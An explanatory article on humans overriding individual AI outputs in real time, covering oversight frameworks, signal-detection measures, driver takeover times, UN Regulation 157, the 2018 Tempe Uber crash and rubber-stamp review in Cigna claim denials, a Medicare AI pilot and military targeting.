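# Human override of individual AI outputs in real time

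## What is a real-time override of an AI output?

A real-time override occurs when a person stops, changes or replaces one output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system before that output takes effect. For example, an AI tool analyses a head CT, a set of X-ray images that show the brain in slices, from a patient who has fallen. It drafts a report that mentions no bleeding. The radiologist on duty checks the images and sees a thin bright rim of blood along the inside of the skull. She corrects this serious error before anyone acts on the draft, signs the report and telephones the neurosurgeons.

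People can also override many other outputs, such as a steering command in a car, a dose from an insulin pump or a command that an AI agent is about to run on a computer. The person who can override the output is the reviewer, whatever their job title. Lawmakers rely heavily on reviewers, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that merely including a human is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrongful or harmful outcomes, often because organisations set up the oversight badly or the person lacks control over the system.

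### Correcting one output and correcting the system

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar, divides human oversight into layers, separating the correction of single outputs from changes to the system that produces them. In the real-time layer, people "halt, modify, or override single AI outputs" before harm occurs. The framework's example is a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report for a specific patient. In the systemic layer, developers and senior staff study results across many cases, then retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, officials enforce regulations and contracts, for instance when a hospital's compliance officer orders a vendor to retrain its model. Retraining protects future patients but comes too late for the patient whose scan is being read now, who needs the radiologist's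 correction.

An override happens in real time if a person corrects the output before it takes effect. The person may have a fraction of a second to correct a steering command and several minutes to correct a draft report.

Gaube and colleagues break the reviewer's work into four steps, which in the head CT case run as follows.

**Monitoring.** The radiologist compares the tool's output with the images, the patient's history and any earlier scans. Besides the draft text, the output may include a flag in the work queue, a probability score and a coloured overlay. Monitoring succeeds only if evidence of an error is available and the reviewer notices it and interprets it correctly. In this case, the rim of blood must show up on the scan, and the radiologist must look at that part of it and recognise the brightness as blood rather than a flaw in the image. A radiologist who read only the draft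 could not catch the error, because a report that omits the finding looks just like a report of a healthy brain.

**Assessing risk.** The radiologist then judges how likely the discrepancy is to harm the patient, and how badly. An overlooked haemorrhage can delay surgery, whereas an awkward phrase probably harms nobody. Radiologists also consider how confident they are in their own reading, and disagreeing with the tool is a reason to look again.

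The radiologist can accept the AI's draft, ignore it or override it. Hospitals usually have fixed rules about whom to alert when a scan shows something critical, but radiologists use their professional judgment to decide whether to reject the draft.

**Intervening.** The radiologist changes the report. They may also ask a colleague for a second opinion or call the surgical team. This assumes they have the authority and skill to make the change, and that it is feasible at that moment.

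The steps form a loop because each intervention changes the situation the reviewer is monitoring. Correcting one output can also lead to a systemic measure in another layer. For example, if the radiologist reports the missed bleed, a clinical lead may suspend the tool for that kind of scan.

### Halting, changing and replacing

The three acts require different things of the reviewer. Gaube and colleagues apply their framework to air traffic control and to automated insulin delivery, in which a pump adjusts a diabetic person's insulin according to a glucose sensor. A pump user who feels shaky, a sign of low blood sugar, can halt the output by suspending the pump, even though the display shows a normal reading. An air traffic controller who receives an AI-generated route around a possible collision can change the output by adjusting one of the route's parameters, or replace it by giving the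 pilot a different instruction.

To halt an output, a reviewer needs only a good reason to suspect that something is wrong, but replacing it also requires a better answer. Halting is often safe in a factory. In some other settings, a reviewer who stops the machine must be ready to take over its task. An air traffic controller cannot stop an aircraft in mid-air to think, and a person with type 1 diabetes who leaves an insulin pump off for too long faces dangerously high blood sugar.

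### Prior approval, veto and takeover

Overrides also differ in what happens if the reviewer does nothing.

Under prior approval, the output has no effect until the reviewer accepts it. For example, an email assistant's draft reply goes out only when the user presses "send", and the draft CT report becomes official only when the radiologist signs it.

Under a veto, the output takes effect unless the reviewer stops it within a set time. For example, some smartwatches detect a hard fall and call the emergency services unless the wearer cancels during a countdown. This default allows the watch to call for help when the wearer is unconscious, but it can also cause a false call if someone drops the watch and doesn't cancel in time.

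Under takeover, the AI acts continuously and the person takes control when needed, as when a driver grabs the wheel of a car that is steering itself along a motorway. The driver gets no request to answer, so they have to notice for themselves that the car is drifting towards the barrier.

These arrangements predate modern AI by decades. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people operate the sensors and mechanical arms of remote-controlled undersea vehicles, introduced a much-copied scale of ten levels of automation. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts alone and ignores the human. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco's *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), a US Army report on air defence, reprints a later version of the scale. In that version, the computer needs the operator's prior approval to carry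 out its suggestion at level 5. At level 6 it gives the operator "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". From level 7 upwards the computer acts first and informs the operator afterwards, if at all, so the operator can no longer override a discrete action and can only repair the damage.

Military engineers have their own names for levels 5 and 6. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe "management by consent", in which an operator must approve an action, and "management by exception", in which the operator has a limited time to veto it. The Patriot air defence missile can be set to either. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to approve each launch, while in automatic mode the operator has roughly 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. Cummings and colleagues report that crews typically left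 the Patriot in automatic mode.

The ladder has no rung for takeover, which belongs instead to the distinction between sharing control and trading it. In a discussion of automated driving, de Winter, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, traces this distinction to the same 1978 report. A person and a computer share control when they work on the task at the same time. They trade control when one hands the task to the other and later takes it back. Hawley and colleagues note that the difficult question in trading is when each handover should happen.

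One product can combine several arrangements. An automated insulin pump adjusts the background dose by itself, even while the user sleeps, and the user can suspend it at any time (takeover). For meals, it recommends a dose that the user accepts or rejects (prior approval).

### What makes a reviewer effective

A stop button does not make an override possible if it is broken or if the person beside it does not know when to press it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions.

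The first is **causal power**, which means the reviewer must be able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much power is enough depends on the setting. A worker beside a factory robot might need a stop button, while a university admissions officer may need only the ability to disregard the software's recommendation. Sterz and colleagues contrast this with "pseudo-options", which only seem to offer influence, such as a malfunctioning stop button or a workplace that ignores the reviewer's actions by default. An unattractive option is still a real one, so a worker who can halt an entire production line has causal power even if halting it would be very expensive. Too little time can remove causal power altogether, because a reviewer who has a split second to press a button may not physically manage it.

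**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation. The reviewer has to understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would do. They don't need to know everything. The radiologist can see the blood on the scan while knowing little about how the AI tool works internally.

**Self-control** means that the reviewer can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Exhaustion or boredom can destroy this ability. Sterz and colleagues consider oversight of a fleet of self-driving vehicles ineffective if the work is so uneventful that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander. On this view, the job is at least partly at fault, and telling the supervisor to concentrate will not fix it. Fast reactions do count as self-controlled, so someone who hits the stop button milliseconds before a robot injures a colleague has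 made a real decision.

Finally, the reviewer needs **fitting intentions**, meaning that they want to reduce the risk. A racist admissions officer could use overrides to push down applicants whom the software had ranked fairly. More ordinarily, a recruiter may find that the duty to hire the best candidates conflicts with the duty to correct unfair rankings. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on co-design workshops, acknowledges that interface designers may be unable to prevent bad intentions, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make good ones more likely.

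According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. An organisation therefore cannot fairly blame a reviewer if it gave them no workable way to intervene. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that people in the role sense this. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants with one. This result is about how responsible people feel, so it does not show how many crashes a real choice would prevent.

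An obvious weakness of the definition is that words like "sufficient" and "fitting" are vague. Sterz and colleagues keep them vague on purpose, because effectiveness comes in degrees and the requirements for an insulin pump differ from those for a hiring tool. They don't specify how much is enough. A reviewer can also meet the conditions for one output and fail them for the next, since a radiologist who spots an obvious haemorrhage may lack the evidence to spot a subtle one. Judging a reviewer over a whole week's work therefore requires counting how often they meet the conditions.

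### Four outcomes and three rates

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the reviewer's task as signal detection, a framework that psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. Here the signal is an error. An output is either wrong or correct, and the reviewer either overrides it or accepts it, which makes four possible outcomes. Suppose that an AI tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and that the reviewer's decisions fall out like this (the numbers are invented):

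| | Output is wrong (20) | Output is correct (980) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer overrides it | Error caught: 15 | Correct output overridden: 49 |
| Reviewer accepts it | Error missed: 5 | Correct output accepted: 931 |

Three rates summarise the table:

- The **error rate** is the share of all outputs that are wrong before any review: 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2%.
- The **catch rate** is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer stops or corrects: 15 ÷ 20 = 75%.
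- The **false override rate** is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly stops or changes: 49 ÷ 980 = 5%.

A reviewer catches an error only by addressing it. If an AI draft omits a haemorrhage and the radiologist only polishes the wording, the radiologist has missed the error. Experiments have measured how often radiologists miss errors in this way.

Because the rates have different denominators, a reviewer can do well on one and poorly on another. The reviewer in the table accepts 95% of correct outputs, but only 15 of their 64 overrides, or 23%, fix an error. Correct outputs are so much more common than wrong ones that even a low false override rate produces many needless overrides. Overall accuracy is not very informative either. This reviewer makes the right call 946 times out of 1,000, while someone who accepted everything without looking would make the right call 980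 times but catch no errors. A hospital's preference between the two should depend on how much harm a missed error does compared with a needless override.

The catch rate is no better as a sole measure, because a reviewer can reach 100% by rejecting every output. Signal detection theory deals with this by separating two things: how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and how much evidence they require before they act. In the standard version of the theory, the strength of the evidence for an error varies along a bell curve, with one curve for correct outputs and another, shifted upwards, for wrong ones. The distance between the two curves measures the reviewer's ability:

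d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For the reviewer in the table, d′ is 0.67 − (−1.64), or about 2.3. Suppose the hospital tells this reviewer to be more suspicious, and they catch 18 errors instead of 15. If their ability stays the same, the formula gives a new false override rate of about 15%, so they also override about 147 correct outputs instead of 49. To catch more errors without overriding more correct outputs, the reviewer has to become better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, for example through clearer evidence or better training.

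## How long does a person need to notice and stop an error?

A person can stop an error only if everything they have to do fits into the time budget. They must notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, choose a response and carry it out, and then the machine needs a moment to react:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + machine delay ≤ time budget

The time budget starts when a person could first notice the error and ends when nobody can prevent the harm, which is often well before the harm happens. Suppose a car is driving itself at 100 km/h, or about 28 metres a second, and its software fails to detect a broken-down lorry 150 metres ahead. The car will reach the lorry in 5.4 seconds, but it needs about 55 metres to stop under hard braking (7 m/s²). The driver must therefore start braking within the first 95 metres, which leaves a time budget of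 3.4 seconds.

A driver who brakes after 2.7 seconds has covered 75 metres and stops about 20 metres short of the lorry. One who brakes after 4 seconds hits it at about 54 km/h. If the brakes take an extra 0.2 seconds to engage, the car travels another 5.6 metres at full speed. Researchers usually time the whole sequence because the steps overlap: a driver may move a foot to the pedal while still working out what is in the road.

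### How quickly drivers take over

Driving is the best-measured case. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a simulator while the car drives itself. The researchers then sound an alarm or put a hazard in the road, and time how long the volunteer takes to steer, brake or press a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. The mean of the 520 average takeover times from these studies was 2.72 seconds.

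Average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because the tasks differed. In one of the faster experiments, which averaged 0.87 seconds, participants only had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. In the slowest, participants were watching a 60-second countdown and had little reason to hurry.

Many of the studies compared two conditions directly, which helps to show what slows people down or speeds them up. Zhang and colleagues found these average differences:

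| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | +0.29 s |
| Alarm instead of no alarm | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Alarm with sound or vibration instead of a purely visual one | −1.41 s |

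The results for closed eyes, traffic and alarm type each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no clear effect, even though reactions slow as people get older. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may compensate by driving more cautiously.

It may seem worrying that drivers respond more slowly when they have more time. But a driver who isn't in a hurry can check the mirrors and adjust their seat before taking the wheel, and the extra time usually exceeds the extra delay. In a review of 25 earlier studies that Zhang and colleagues summarise, drivers with a time budget of 3 seconds took over after 1.14 seconds on average, while those with 7 seconds took 3.04. (These researchers count the time budget up to the collision itself, so part of what remains goes on braking.)

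Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-emergency takeovers. They asked 26 people aged 20 to 52, in a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h), to take control at random moments during normal motorway driving. The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* in the engineering magazine *Eureka*. At that speed, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Drivers busy with another task responded more slowly, and their times varied more.

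The range of takeover times matters more for safety than any average. If designers set the time budget at the mean takeover time, a large share of drivers will miss it. In The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, Stanton said that the challenge is "accommodating the full range of response times". The researchers also warned against using data from emergencies to decide how much notice drivers need for a routine handover.

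The pooled averages probably make drivers look faster than they are, because they leave out people who never responded and because most of the studies put each participant through several conditions, so many had practised. But only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and people in a simulator may be slower because they know they can't get hurt. Zhang and colleagues decline to say how long a safe time budget would be, but they cite two earlier reviews. According to one, anything under 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver; according to the other, 10 seconds seems adequate.

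### Acting before understanding

Takeover time ends at a driver's first action, which may come before they know what is happening around them. In many of the experiments, timing stopped once the driver had turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way down, and a driver can do either without first looking at the next lane.

The difference matters most when time is short. Zhang and colleagues point to experiments in which drivers with little time or heavy mental workloads took over quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. A fast takeover can therefore signal danger. Liang (2025), a transport researcher at Delft, writes that drivers who have more time generally take longer to resume control but perform better when they do.

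Drivers also need time to get their hands into position. In another experiment by Zhang's group, they took longer to move their arms from what they had been doing to the steering wheel than to perceive and process the alarm. But an alarm is much easier to understand than a road. The alarm is a signal to take over, whereas the driver has to look around to find out whether a motorcycle is coming up on the left. If the driver in the lorry example swerves after 1.5 seconds without checking, they may avoid the lorry but hit the motorcycle.

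Better alarms help only to a limited extent. Zhang and colleagues found that alarms indicating where the hazard was did not make drivers respond faster, although they might improve the manoeuvre that follows. They recommend that future systems give drivers more time, for example with longer-range sensors or cars that send each other warnings.

### The ten-second handover in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets a minimum time for one kind of handover. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorway-type roads without further input from the driver. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but amendments that took effect in 2023 allow up to 130 km/h.

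When the system reaches its limits, it must issue a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the request has to come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. For something unexpected, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the request must come as soon as the system detects the problem. The handover then runs as follows:

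1. The car shows a visual warning and adds a sound, a vibration or both. It also switches off any film or game on its built-in screens.
2. The system keeps driving. It may slow down, but it normally may not stop yet.
3. Within 4 seconds, the warning must become more insistent and include a physical signal that the driver can feel.
4. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" to bring itself to a standstill. It may not begin this until at least 10 seconds after the request, except after a severe failure of the car or the system.
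5. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally by no more than 4 m/s². It stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or simply its own lane.

A car that holds a speed of 100 km/h for the full 10 seconds travels 278 metres before it starts this manoeuvre. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another 7 seconds and 96 metres. The driver can take over at any point during those 17 seconds. Some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study would still have been too slow, though they had no escalating alarm. Under the regulation, a driver who responds too late finds the car stopping or stopped. This is usually much better than finding it out of control, but a stationary car in a motorway lane is still a hazard.

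The system must also check that the driver is available to take over. It monitors signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, and at least two of these must have confirmed the driver's availability within the last 30 seconds. If they haven't, the car warns the driver and issues a transition demand no more than 15 seconds later. It also issues one if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt.

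Under the United Nations rules, taking hold of the wheel during a handover switches the system off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. This only partly addresses the problem of drivers taking the wheel before they understand the traffic, since they may be looking at the road without having made sense of it yet.

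If a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the car to brake by itself, at full force if necessary. The car may even weaken or block a driver's input that would cause a crash. The summary of GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) lists changes to lane changing and terminology, which suggests that the supplement left these rules alone. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026.

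### The Tempe crash

The car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system. Uber relied on a single employee in the driver's seat to deal with emergencies, and its procedures told her to watch the road with her hands hovering above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake. At 9:58 pm, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a street where there was no crosswalk, and the car was approaching at about 44 mph (71 km/h).

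Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the following sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
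| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, registers an unknown, static object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that the object will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, still not in the car's path | Looking down |
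| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, but suppresses braking and gives no alert | Looking down |
| About 1.0 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Turns the wheel |

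The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system had been detecting something in the road for more than five seconds, but its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified the object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" was moving steadily into the car's path.

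Someone would have had to brake at full force about two seconds before impact to stop the car short of Herzberg. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see her and start to respond, and concludes that this would probably have been enough. The lower figure applies to a driver who noticed her only once the car had come out of a bend. Zhang and colleagues' average for highly urgent situations is 2.25 seconds, so it might have been close for a driver who saw her late, although someone already watching the road with a foot above the brake should be faster than average.

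Even late braking could have saved Herzberg, because a slower car would have given her time to get out of the way. Uber's setup switched off the SUV's own safety system during automated driving, and Volvo simulated how that system would have responded. Assuming its sensors worked perfectly, it would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked by itself at 1.4 seconds. Without the driver's help, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulated variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

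Uber's alert gave the operator 0.2 seconds to respond, less than a third of the fastest average response time in Zhang and colleagues' collection. The alert came too late to help, so the operator's only realistic chance was to notice the danger without it.

She was not looking, and had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone, which streamed a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the driving system's tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no such activity. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to guard against complacency, a well-known result of monitoring automation for long periods. Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one the previous autumn.

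*Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (Streetsblog SF, 2019) reports that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family and that prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Stopping the clock

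Prior approval lets a person look for errors before an output takes effect. An incorrect draft of a CT report harms nobody while it waits for a signature, so the radiologist can spend thirty seconds or ten minutes checking it. Under a veto or a takeover, the person must act before time runs out. Designers can choose how long a veto window lasts, and Patriot crews have roughly 15 seconds to reject a launch. In a takeover, speed and distance largely determine the time available, and designers can extend it only by detecting problems earlier or making the machine slow down.

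But prior approval prevents only the harm that the output would cause. If the patient has a bleed, blood keeps collecting inside the skull while the draft waits for approval, and every extra minute spent on one scan delays the next patient in the queue. Requiring approval for every steering correction in a car wouldn't work either, because the car could reach a bend before the driver answered.

Waiting for a person to act did harm in Tempe too. Uber's engineers had programmed the one-second pause before emergency braking to give the system time to check for a false alarm or the operator time to take over. During that second, the car travelled about 19 metres. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. The company told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, although by then it was testing its cars at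 no more than 25 mph.

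## What happens when outputs arrive faster than people can review them?

Prior approval gives a reviewer as long as they need to check one output, but others keep arriving. If outputs arrive faster than people can check them, either the outputs wait longer and longer or reviewers spend less time on each. Software teams already face this choice when AI agents write code faster than colleagues can read it. Under a veto, any output that nobody reviews in time takes effect.

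### How many reviewers does it take?

A simple formula gives the number of reviewers who must be on duty:

reviewers needed = outputs per hour × hours per review ÷ share of time each reviewer spends reviewing

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs in 24 hours, or about 42 an hour, and each takes five minutes to check. Checking them all would take 83 hours a day, enough work for about 3.5 reviewers round the clock. Reviewers also need breaks. If they spend 80% of a shift on reviews, the number needed rises to 4.3, so the organisation must have five people on duty at all times. That requires 21 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. A single reviewer working all 24 hours without breaks would have 86 seconds for each output.

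Some slack is also necessary to keep waits short. Outputs arrive unevenly, and a reviewer can clear a backlog only in the time that new arrivals leave free. The simplest formula in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average wait before a review begins:

average wait = time per review × load ÷ (1 − load)

The load is the share of time for which the reviewer is busy. With five-minute reviews, the waits are:

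| Load | Average wait, in review times | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 45 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | 8 hours 15 minutes |

An increase from 9.6 to 11.4 outputs an hour raises this reviewer's load from 80% to 95% and makes the average wait almost five times as long. If outputs arrive faster than the reviewer can check them, the queue grows without limit. One person working round the clock could check 288 of the 1,000 daily outputs, so the backlog would grow by 712 a day.

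The formula assumes a single reviewer, random arrivals and review times that vary widely. If every review took exactly five minutes, waits would be half as long but would climb just as steeply. Waits are shorter when several reviewers share one queue. In the example, outputs would wait an average of about 7 minutes with four reviewers and just over 1 minute with five.

It also assumes that reviewers keep taking five minutes however long the queue gets. But they can hurry, and their employer may want them to. A short queue can therefore mean either that an organisation has enough reviewers or that its reviewers are barely checking the outputs.

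### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated how Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, rejected claims. In many states, a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. Cigna used software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to compare each treatment with a list of diagnoses that justified it. When the codes didn't match, the claim went to a doctor for rejection. A former Cigna doctor said that doctors signed off claims in batches: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

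One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even a doctor who did nothing else for eight hours every working day would have had less than 10 seconds for each.

Careful review would have required far more doctors. At five minutes each, 300,000 denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 75 people. It would also have eliminated the savings. Cigna had been paying for one nerve test without reviewing the claims. In 2014, it estimated that adding the test to the list would let it deny 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per claim. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, with checks by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars.

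Cigna (2023) called the coverage inaccurate and described PxDx as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". The program did apply fixed rules rather than machine learning, so the case is not evidence of how often modern AI makes mistakes. But a doctor needs just as long to judge a denial proposed by either kind of software.

In a longer reply, Cigna said the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. According to Cigna, the denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. It said nobody goes without care because of the check, which comes after treatment, and that doctors in its network should not bill patients for a refused claim. These points suggest that the harm was limited, but they don't rebut the 1.2-second figure. Cigna also said its medical directors review claims with mismatched codes,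 but did not say how long these reviews take.

Some denials were wrong. For example, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no earlier record of a deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

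Patients sued Cigna, and in 2025 a federal judge let part of their case proceed. Their insurance plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), the judge rejected Cigna's argument that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The ruling did not decide whether Cigna broke the law, and the two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026.

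### Human review in a Medicare pilot

In January 2026, Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, launched a pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there must now request "prior authorization" before treatment to be sure of payment for any of 13 services, such as spinal injections for back pain. Private contractors use AI to help assess the requests.

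The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, promises that a clinician with relevant expertise will review every refusal before it is issued. According to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, contractors should normally answer within 72 hours, and CMS wants "auto-approvals" wherever possible, which lets software handle straightforward requests quickly.

In practice, many requests waited much longer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the agency's records, and one status report it obtained mentions a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. In February, CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some of them for 23 days, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews*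 (2026) reports that CMS also demanded a corrective action plan from Virtix Health, the Washington contractor, for missing the 72-hour deadline.

*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma rancher who drove to the clinic for his usual injection and learned that he now needed permission. He had to return about a month later and spent 10 hours on the road in all. The *Snapshot Report* from the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell describes a 78-year-old retired mailman whose back pain kept him from driving or leaving the house. Virtix refused his injection, then approved it on appeal more than seven weeks after the first request. Doctors in the University of Washington's medical system waited an average of 15 to 20 days for answers. Cantwell opposes the pilot, and her office chose a striking case, but the agency's own letters confirm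 that long delays occurred.

These delays don't prove that the contractors had too few clinicians. EFF's records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. If each refusal took 15 minutes to review, the work would have occupied only about ten people full time. The agency's letters cite other causes, including unsent decision letters and an online portal that opened late. The New Jersey contractor took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes, while the Arizona contractor blamed technical problems and a rushed start. As Hanson notes, the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

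It is harder to tell how thorough the promised human review is. AASM, a US association for sleep medicine, cites a Washington Post analysis, quoted in EFF's lawsuit, which found that contractors initially approved 62% of requests in Texas and 84% after human review. If those figures are right, people reversed more than half of the initial refusals. They may have caught errors by the software, or doctors may have sent in missing paperwork. In June, the Office of Representative Suzan DelBene (2026) sent a letter asking how many refusals doctors appeal and how many of those the contractors overturn.

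The contractors also have a reason to let a refusal stand, because they earn a share of the money that Medicare saves. They earn nothing from a refusal that a patient overturns on appeal. Poor quality scores also reduce their pay, but EFF found that the reduction is only 5–10%.

### Choosing targets in war

An error in choosing a military target can kill people, which no appeal can undo. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants (Abraham, 2024). The account relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence sources, as The Conversation points out. In a passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, one of them recalled spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male. The source said that human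 reviewers often served only as a "rubber stamp".

The investigation also put Lavender's error rate at 10%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Its examples of errors include a person with the same name as a Hamas member and someone who had inherited a phone number. An officer spending 20 seconds on each target can review 180 in an hour, and at that error rate 18 would be wrong. Checking only that the target is male would not catch a man who shares a militant's name. As the sources describe it, the check could not have caught most of these errors, even if officers had carried it out perfectly.

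The Israeli army disputes this account, saying that the system's data is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. Both sides agree that software helped identify targets but disagree about how much people contributed. The 20-second and 10% figures come from anonymous testimony, whereas Cigna's 1.2-second figure came from company documents.

Two years later, the United States used the Maven Smart System, built largely by the software company Palantir, in its war against Iran. Senior US officials said it helped identify priority targets and choose weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Air Force Times, citing The Washington Post, reported that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, the same pace as the example of 1,000 outputs a day.

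People may still have checked the targets carefully at that pace. Half an hour of checking for each of 1,000 targets would take about 26 reviewers on duty at 80% load, which the US military could easily supply. Planners can also check fixed sites before a war begins. But Maven's supporters praise it for needing fewer people. A retired colonel who had led the system's development in an army corps said it let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower, according to Hvylya, which cites The Economist. Each person would then handle ten times as many targets, and could check them as carefully as before only if the software had taken over enough of their other work.

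On that first day, 28 February 2026, a missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) puts the death toll at 165, including 110 schoolgirls, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports at least 175 deaths. The Arms Control Association cites a New York Times report that investigators had found the United States responsible.

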